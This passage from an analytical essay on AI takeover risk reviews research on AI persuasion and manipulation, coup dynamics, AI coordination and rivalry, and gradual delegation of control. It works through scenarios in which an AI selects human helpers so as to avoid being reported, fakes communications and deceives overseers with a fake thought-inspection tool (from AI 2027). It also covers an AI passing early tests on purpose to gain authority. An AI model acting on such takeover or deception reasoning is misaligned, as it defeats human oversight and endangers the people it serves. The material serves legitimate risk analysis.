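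In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with the effect of chatting with an AI about a neutral topic.

Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose which policies to argue about and spent about eight hours on paid research. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The third group were the best performers in a tournament the researchers had held for 1,154 members of the public. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

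| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, and no individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

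In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers competed with the model Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real donations for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had previously raised more than £800,000. Everyone they talked to had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

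This is a big lead over professionals working for a cause they knew well, but the sums were tiny. By comparison, the firm's own donors to the charity had given about £36.50 each on average. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, also found that appeals written by AI raised slightly more than those written by people, with only ten cents at stake.

### Where the AI's lead came from

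Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways. First, they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. These debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward they used about 50 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

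The AI normally replied in under a second, with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then made the AI write replies of about the same length at about the same speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from how much it could say in the time available, not from a deeper understanding of the people it was talking to. Slowing it down cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The claims did not have to be true, and people were very bad at noticing when they were false. It is less clear why more claims persuade better. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include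 the one that matters to a particular person, or a long list may look like a strong case.

The AI would keep its advantage in speed outside an experiment, where nobody will slow it down. Even the slowed AI did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and its owner could run thousands of copies. But speed helps only with people who will read long messages, and the AI's advantage may come partly from the debaters having to type. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who took 95 seconds to type 54 words could have said nearly 240 in that time. The AI's lead might be much smaller in a face-to-face argument, which these experiments did not test.

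### What other experiments found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Results varied widely between studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and in most comparisons the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. These findings are compatible with the newer ones if AI has improved and gains most from being able to reply.

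*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in 2025 that tested AI on opinions people care about more. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates in a national election. The conversations changed their preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and much of the persuasion again came from relevant facts. However, political advertisements are not very persuasive, and a change in preference may not change how someone votes.

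Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect of advice on how much people gave to charity. More than 400 people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who first discussed it with an AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who had no advice. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

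People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it had little effect on them because it mostly endorsed what they already wanted. It did so in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers.

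Advice like this gives an AI no power in Dahl's sense. But Maier and colleagues asked the AI to give advice, not to change anyone's mind, so the experiment cannot show what a trusted adviser with its own aim could achieve.

### Acting against one's own interests

None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving a few pence to charity hardly counts as acting against one's own interests. A direct test would be unethical, since researchers would have to try to talk volunteers into ruining themselves, but a few experiments have come closer.

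*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden aims in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one task, people thought they were testing an investment service, while the AI steered them towards one of two invented funds. The AI changed more minds than a set of cards arguing for the same fund, and it made people more willing to stake a bonus of about £1 on their choice.

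The AI was much less effective when the choice was between two food supplements, where it did not get significantly more people to spend their bonus. Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful. The researchers compared the AI only with the cards, so they did not test whether it was better than a trained person. The riskier fund was not necessarily a bad choice.

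In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Sabour and colleagues report a more worrying finding, that chatbots with hidden aims could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even when nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use. However, human swindlers often do this too, and the prediction is about whether AI does it better.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of an AI with that of humans. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent and the human partners 18 percent. Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

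This is the best evidence so far against the prediction, but it is weak. With 22 participants, the percentages amount to about ten people against four. The human partners had only six hours of training and recommended a different app than the AI did. Installing an app also takes little effort. Nobody has properly tested the prediction yet.

Even if the prediction is right, it may offer less protection than it seems to, because people who act against their own interests often don't know it. The victim of a fraud thinks she is making a good investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest argument. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the person who mixes the proteins can help destroy humanity while believing that he is just doing a well-paid job. An AI with money could get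 a lot of work done this way without being more persuasive than an ordinary employer.

### Why so little is visible outside experiments

If AI is very persuasive, its effects should be visible in elections and public debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for these effects and found almost none. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

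That is weak evidence, since a party can lose for many reasons and an advertisement, unlike a chatbot, cannot reply to people. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more useful. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied.

Combining this figure with the experimental results shows how much the low reply rate matters. Suppose that everyone who replied shifted by 12.9 points, which is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found immediately after a conversation with an AI. The average shift among all the voters who received a message would then be

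0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points

Even this shift would mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. If the AI's effect were 1.9 points instead of 12.9, the campaign's average shift would be 0.03 points.

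Tadepalli describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention and read long messages full of information, and they probably do not hold their views very strongly. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even if the conversation costs almost nothing.

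Once a conversation has started, people may resist an AI less than another person. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They tended to think of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Telling people they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect them from persuasion.

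In an election, voters also hear from the other side. If both campaigns use equally persuasive AI, much of its effect may cancel out. But an AI pursuing a goal its users had never thought about might face no organised opposition.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI is better than an average person but worse than an average professional at influencing people overall, which involves much more than winning an argument, including building relationships and movements.

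Linch also describes an experiment outside the laboratory, in which researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts seem to have been more successful than about 98 percent of human users. They also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. The experiment was arguably unethical, but a hostile AI would have no reason to be more honest. The result fits Tadepalli's explanation, because the forum's users had asked for arguments and were ready to read them.

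### Winning over a few people

Campaigns have to win over large numbers of strangers, many of whom want to be left alone, whereas an AI assistant already has its users' attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. An assistant could wait for a good moment to bring up a subject, then return to it before the effect of the last conversation faded. It is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

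An assistant could also build trust over a long time. Someone who has received good tax and health advice from an AI for a year may follow its next suggestion without checking it. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because nearly all of them involved strangers who talked once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. But the AI itself could become a trusted adviser to many users.

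*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) argues that it would be enough for an AI to be substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. Its arguments would not need to work like hypnosis. One way to influence people is to change what they expect others to do. A general who would never start a coup might join one if he believed all the other generals supported it.

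*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could try to influence a politician's allies, voters and news sources at the same time as the politician. It would need access to all of them, and the AI systems these people used would have to cooperate or at least not expose one another. Politicians already deal with advisers who exaggerate and contradict each other, and they get by partly because one adviser can point out another's mistakes. This would help less if the subject became too complicated for politicians to follow the argument.

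The more people an AI asks for help, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose it needs one helper, and one person in a thousand would agree. If it asks 5,000 strangers, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. But if one stranger in a hundred reports the request, it can expect about 50 reports.

Now suppose the AI knows its users well enough to pick 20 people who each have a 10 percent chance of agreeing to help and only a 2 percent chance of reporting it. It then has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one helper and a 67 percent chance of not being reported by anyone. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant that knows its users could be more dangerous than a more eloquent AI that has to approach strangers.

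The calculation changes if the AI needs one particular person, such as the engineer who controls access to a laboratory. Its chance of success is then only that person's 10 percent chance of agreeing. If the laboratory requires two people to approve each request, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the AI's chance falls to 1 percent, assuming the two decide independently. They might not if both asked the same assistant for advice.

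## Allies and rivals

Ruling a country takes the obedience of millions of people, whereas getting into a locked laboratory may take the agreement of only one or two. A dictator relies on police officers to make arrests in distant cities, and they obey partly because they expect their colleagues to obey. If enough of them stopped expecting it, his orders would have no effect, however intelligent he was. An AI that wanted to rule people would need them to obey it in the same way, or machines to do the work of those who obey. It might also face other AIs that wanted power for themselves or were working for its opponents.

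### Power as shared expectation

Military coups show how much power depends on expectations. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing, rather than as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

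Suppose a coup needs six of a country's ten army commanders. Two will join regardless, two never will, and each of the other six will join only if he expects at least five other commanders to do so. If these six expect one another to stay out, they stay out, and the coup fails with two supporters. If they expect one another to join, each expects seven other commanders to take part, so all six join and the coup succeeds with eight. The plan, the weapons and the commanders' opinions of the government are the same in both cases, and in both cases everyone's expectations turn out to be correct.

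A moderate change in confidence can decide the result. Each of the six needs at least three of the other five to join him and the two enthusiasts. If he gives each of the five an independent 30 percent chance of joining, his chance of getting at least three is 16 percent. At 90 percent each, it is over 99 percent.

People who plan coups try to seize the radio station. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that a broadcast works because every officer knows that the others have heard it too. A tweet is much less useful, because nobody knows who else has seen it. *Power Lies Trembling*, an online review of Singh's book and two others, recounts how Jerry Rawlings, a low-level soldier in Ghana, took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government helped him by broadcasting pleas not to cooperate with him, which made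 it look weak.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, finds Singh's theory useful but thinks it relies too heavily on Ghana and underrates ideology. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army supported them. Few of the colleagues believed this once they learned that Hitler was alive, because they knew how loyal the soldiers were to him. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory would suggest, but the president replied through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

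An AI that talks to millions of people separately is more like Twitter than the radio, because each person doesn't know what the others have heard. It might tell every general that the others were on its side, but any of them could call the others to check. If the AI also controlled the telephones, it could fake their answers. But it would have to control nearly every channel of communication, and the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey failed because the plotters missed one.

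Rulers also have to reward their supporters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every leader depends on a group of essential supporters, and in Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), a talk about their book, they apply this to democracies as well as dictatorships. In a simple version of the theory, a leader has revenue R and needs W supporters, who can come from a pool of S people. A challenger who took over would offer each new supporter R/W, but a current supporter would have only a W/S chance of being among them. By changing sides, a supporter can therefore expect

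(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

and the leader has to pay only slightly more than that. If R is $100 million and S is 10,000, each supporter costs about $10,000. A dictator who needs 100 supporters spends $1 million and keeps the rest, while a leader who needs 5,000 spends $50 million. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that powerful supporters often have a base of their own, so they may lose less than the formula implies when a leader falls.

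An AI with money could pay supporters too, and it would need fewer of them if machines did the work of soldiers and officials. If machines did all of it, the AI would need no human supporters (W would be zero), so no human could bring it down by changing sides. The AI would then depend on whatever was running the machines, which would probably be other AIs or copies of itself.

### Whether AIs would work together better than people

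There are good reasons to expect AIs to coordinate better than generals do. A commander can only guess what his colleagues will do. In 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove their president, but for a long time they could not agree to act because meeting without him would have looked suspicious. An AI can reason that an identical copy in the same situation will probably make the same choice, and copies can also communicate very quickly. If every copy has the same aim, none of them needs a reward for cooperating.

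Copies of an AI that have the same aim can still be rivals, depending on what the aim is. Copies that all want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible have nothing to fight over, but if each wants its own work to get the highest score, they are competitors.

Being alike can also make it harder to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running Google's Gemini completed about 5.5 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The agents chose the most popular option about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading out the choices within each group. Any group of copies could easily fix this problem by numbering its members.

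*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that ran the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because treating even 27 patients out of 100 brings the average to $1,445.

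The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same model had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

Agents in teams tended to do their own part and leave the rest to others. They were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harmful result when they found one. These habits statistically accounted for most of the gap in the sepsis task, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

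A plot by AIs could fail in a similar way if each agent did its part but none checked whether the whole plan would work. But the plotters could also put one agent in charge. The teams' bad performance on safety made them more dangerous to patients, so it is a poor reason to feel safer around teams of AIs.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person while drawing on something shared, such as a computing budget. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for the model Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

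| What the agents shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents after the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than one agent in groups of four and eight |
| A queue for adding code to a project | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| A clinic's calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 95.3 |

The fixes included a team leader, a list of priorities or stricter instructions. The single agent did not get the same help, so the last column shows how much teams can improve, not that they are better than one agent.

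As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a person's special request was nearly always sent to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, agents also made unsupported claims about people.

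Neither study tested AIs that shared a goal of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents a common task, but it was somebody else's, and developers train such agents to stay within their assigned job. An agent that cared about the result would have more reason to check everyone's work. Paliskara and colleagues gave their agents no common goal, since each person wanted something different. They also mention that many agents worked together on OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, so big teams can succeed at very hard tasks.

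Karnofsky assumes that hundreds of millions of AIs would coordinate against people. This is plausible if they are copies with the same aim for the world, but much less so if they work for different owners. Today's teams of AIs are clumsy, but simple changes fixed much of that, and a more capable AI could probably make those changes itself.

### Rivals and the value of a lead

Even if all the copies of one AI worked together, they might face AIs built by other companies and countries. Some of those AIs might be guarding the systems the copies wanted to take over. People who expect a single AI to dominate usually argue that it would get so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered.

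Whether a small lead grows depends on the shape of progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If ability doubles every six months, an AI that is six months behind is always half as capable as the leader. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio increases. Suppose the leader's ability after t months is 24/(24 − t), and a rival follows the same path six months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

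(30 − t)/(24 − t)

The leader's advantage is a factor of 1.25 at the start, 2 after eighteen months and 7 after twenty-three. As with the self-improving AI discussed earlier, growth would slow down before it became infinite, but the leader might have won by then. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power a hundredfold, because whoever made it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

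Buterin nevertheless disputes the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which the leading AI kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives this AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it also has people curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

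Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, the number would fall to 0.83 and the outbreak would die out. These factors are guesses, and a weapon designed to get around the defences might spread more easily than measles. Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might still be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

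Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers could use AI to find flaws before releasing a program, and each person could have an AI that checked what other AIs told them. All these defences work only if the leading AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all the defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead, so he wants to prevent that by spreading AI capabilities more widely.

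In his reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, agrees that a friendly AI at a rival company could prepare countermeasures in time against any particular attack. But he thinks it probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead, because the leading AI could think of an attack it had missed or sabotage its work. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, though at least one would also need an AI on people's side. Tom Davidson answered in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems manageable if building the physical means of a takeover takes years.

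The more serious objection is that the defenders' AIs might not be loyal. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski pointed out that the best AIs would all be allies and people would rely on them for the defences, so the AIs could do poor work on the important ones. Even hundreds of competing companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and becoming suspicious if the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts this would work, because people rarely agree on which omissions are suspicious.

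Several disloyal AIs might also prefer to fight each other. Lukas Finnveden thinks they would probably join forces against humanity and divide the gains. One commenter replied that people could offer one of them a better deal. If three AIs would each get a third of the world's future resources, people could offer one of them 80 percent for helping to defeat the other two. That AI would expect to gain from changing sides if its chance of winning with people was more than 42 percent of its chance with the other AIs, because (1/3)/0.8 is about 0.42. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people couldn't check that the AI would keep its side of the bargain or force it to. That is a strong reason not to trust such a deal, but the possibility of one could still make AIs wary of each other.

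### Trading, taxing or stealing

Even if one AI became too strong for anyone to resist, it might not take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants zinc they own, which it can buy or steal. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by allowing it, the AI is better off buying the zinc.

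Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People who lose everything will move to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes less from them to keep them there. Thompson then removes the rivals too. Even then, the AI can do better by taxing people than by robbing them completely, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce more.

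To see when taxing pays, let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, and s what it gets in each later year from people who have mostly stopped working. T is what it gets every year by taxing them, and δ is the value it puts on a unit of zinc a year from now, compared with a unit today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

If S is greater than s, this simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s). For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax people as long as δ is at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190.

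Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. The model is a reason to doubt a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term aims, because an impatient AI that was already too strong to stop would take everything at once.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can still protect themselves by producing just enough zinc to live on, because the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. This works only if the AI would rather trade than rob people who have almost nothing. In the case with no rivals, Thompson ranks robbing them above trading.

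All these results except the first depend on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining, it might leave the mining to them so that it could use its computing power for harder problems.

But people also use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for machines. Suppose that after taking everything, it could put mining robots on the land and get 60 units of zinc a year from then on, instead of 10. Taxing people would be the better choice only if δ were at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 60) = 1.5. Since δ cannot be more than 1, the AI would do better without the people, however patient it was. Comparative advantage did not protect farm horses from tractors, because a horse had to produce enough to justify the land that grew its feed.

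The model is more convincing while AI still needs people to run mines and power stations. How long that lasts depends on how quickly robots could replace those workers, and a patient AI would have a strong reason to build the robots. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that they could pay it to limit the harm it does, but such an AI might not want anything they could offer.

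Even where the model holds, people would survive under a ruler they could not remove. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people and argues only that it would have reason to keep its slaves healthy and productive. Premise 4, that people cannot or will not stop the AI, would still be true.

The model also treats humanity as a single player that can decide to produce less, but billions of people would have to make that decision separately. If the AI offered high wages to the first miners who went back to work, each miner would have to guess what the others would do, as the army commanders did. A strike that nearly all of them supported could collapse because each expected the rest to give in.

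## Control that people hand over

Thompson's AI has to buy, tax or steal its zinc. A useful AI might not need to do any of these, because people and institutions would delegate to it the authority, access or resources to do its job. Suppose a freight company has an AI draft its emails to suppliers. The drafts are good, so after a few months the company lets the AI send them. Later it gives the AI a budget for hiring lorries, and then lets it choose the suppliers. Each step saves money, and nobody decides to put an AI in charge. Within a few years the AI is spending millions a month with the company's permission.

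An AI could have or get the means to carry out its plans (premise 3) without exceptional reasoning, because people could delegate control to it. It would only have to do the job well enough that people prefer it to the alternative. The danger depends on whether people can still see what the AI is doing and take the authority back.

### How competition rewards delegation

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so neither can ignore people for long. If AI did the work, this need would disappear. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

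Competition pushes institutions in this direction even if nobody wants the result. In an invented example, half of an industry's firms let AI make most decisions and grow by 20 percent a year. The other half keep people in charge and grow by 10 percent. After t years, the first group's share of the industry is

1.2^t / (1.2^t + 1.1^t)

That comes to 70 percent after ten years and 85 percent after twenty, although no manager has changed their mind about AI.

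People could try to use one institution to correct another, for example, by passing laws that protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies with a lot to gain from replacing workers would lobby against such laws and try to change public opinion. As these companies grew richer, they would have more money to spend on both.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The process might stall if mass unemployment led to riots, or if a financial crash cut off the money for new computers. Governments also don't always neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But AI might replace voters, officials and soldiers, which Norway's oil did not do.

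### Power for whoever gives the orders

Gradual disempowerment requires no malice, but ambitious people could also use delegation to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If AI systems loyal to one person replaced the soldiers and officials whom rulers now depend on, that person could stage a coup with hardly any human supporters. Strikes would do little to stop it, because AI could replace the strikers too.

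Such loyalty might arise without an explicit plan. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy AI-controlled robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to the one after it, until the army bought a compromised system that had passed its security tests. Or a few insiders might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to hack, plan and design weapons.

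In all these cases, the AI's abilities give power to whoever commands it. Making AI obedient would not prevent such a coup and could make it easier. If the AI only seemed obedient, the coup might succeed and the AI might then remove the new ruler.

Forethought's researchers think that countermeasures could reduce the risk to a very low level. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The researchers concede that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the first two routes also assume that institutions are already using it.

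### What people grant in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a story about successive models built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In its darker ending, the AI that eventually kills nearly everyone gets most of its power with official permission.

| When | What people grant | Why they grant it |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | Control of OpenBrain's computer security | The AI is the best hacker available, and the company fears Chinese spies |
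| October 2027 | Continued use, despite signs that the AI is working against the company | A Chinese rival is two months behind |
| November 2027 | More freedom to develop products, lobby the government and help the military | The AI's prototypes are impressive |
| 2028 | A role in the armed forces, and special zones where it plans new factories | The AI convinces the army that China is building terrifying weapons |
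| 2030 | Land where people live | Trillions of dollars are at stake, and the AI's influence over government and media is complete |

By mid-2028 the AI still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It could perhaps have attempted a coup in December 2027. It chose not to because people could probably still have shut it down, and working through the existing political system was safer.

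The people in the story do not know what they are agreeing to. The AI hides evidence that would alarm them and builds a fake tool for inspecting its thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. The AI in this story therefore still needs intelligence even though people hand it control, because keeping their trust takes a great deal of skill.

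A committee of company and government representatives makes the October decision by a vote of 6–4. In the story's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members voting differently would have changed the decision. The company then cuts the copies' shared memory and questions isolated copies about their past research. When they contradict one another, the company shuts the model down. A story cannot show how likely either outcome is, but this one depends on people passing up a real chance to withdraw control.

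### Why organisations might hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor expect real organisations to be more cautious than OpenBrain, especially when mistakes are costly. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. A tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

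They also argue that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

This argument fits into the earlier example about the two groups of firms. Suppose that each year a firm run by AI has a probability d of a failure that destroys it. With many such firms, the group grows on average by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − d) a year. The cautious firms grow by a factor of 1.1, so the two are equal when

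d = 1 − 1.1/1.2 ≈ 8.3 percent

Cautious firms gain ground if ruin is likely enough, and otherwise they lose it. Regulators can raise the cost of carelessness by making firms pay for the harm they cause.

However, d should fall as AI becomes more reliable, and it includes only failures that hurt the firm itself, not harms such as citizens slowly losing influence over their government. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem with social media, where market pressure did not prevent harm and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove what caused the harm. They also exclude military AI, which matters because a government might fear losing a war more than having an accident.

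Narayanan and Kapoor suggest limiting an AI's access, auditing its work, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They would also require an AI to prove itself in minor jobs first. This is a good way to catch an AI that misunderstands instructions, but one that is waiting for more authority would deliberately pass the early tests. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can help detect it by examining an AI's internal workings and using other AIs.

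### Slow and fast delegation in 2026

Utah has been cautious about letting AI prescribe medicine. In autumn 2026 it allowed an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. The AI can choose only from preapproved skin treatments, and the trial ends on October 5, 2027.

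Other trials in the state let AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 percent after that. The Utah Department of Commerce sets targets for another company, Legion. Legion's AI must agree with doctors on more than 98 percent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

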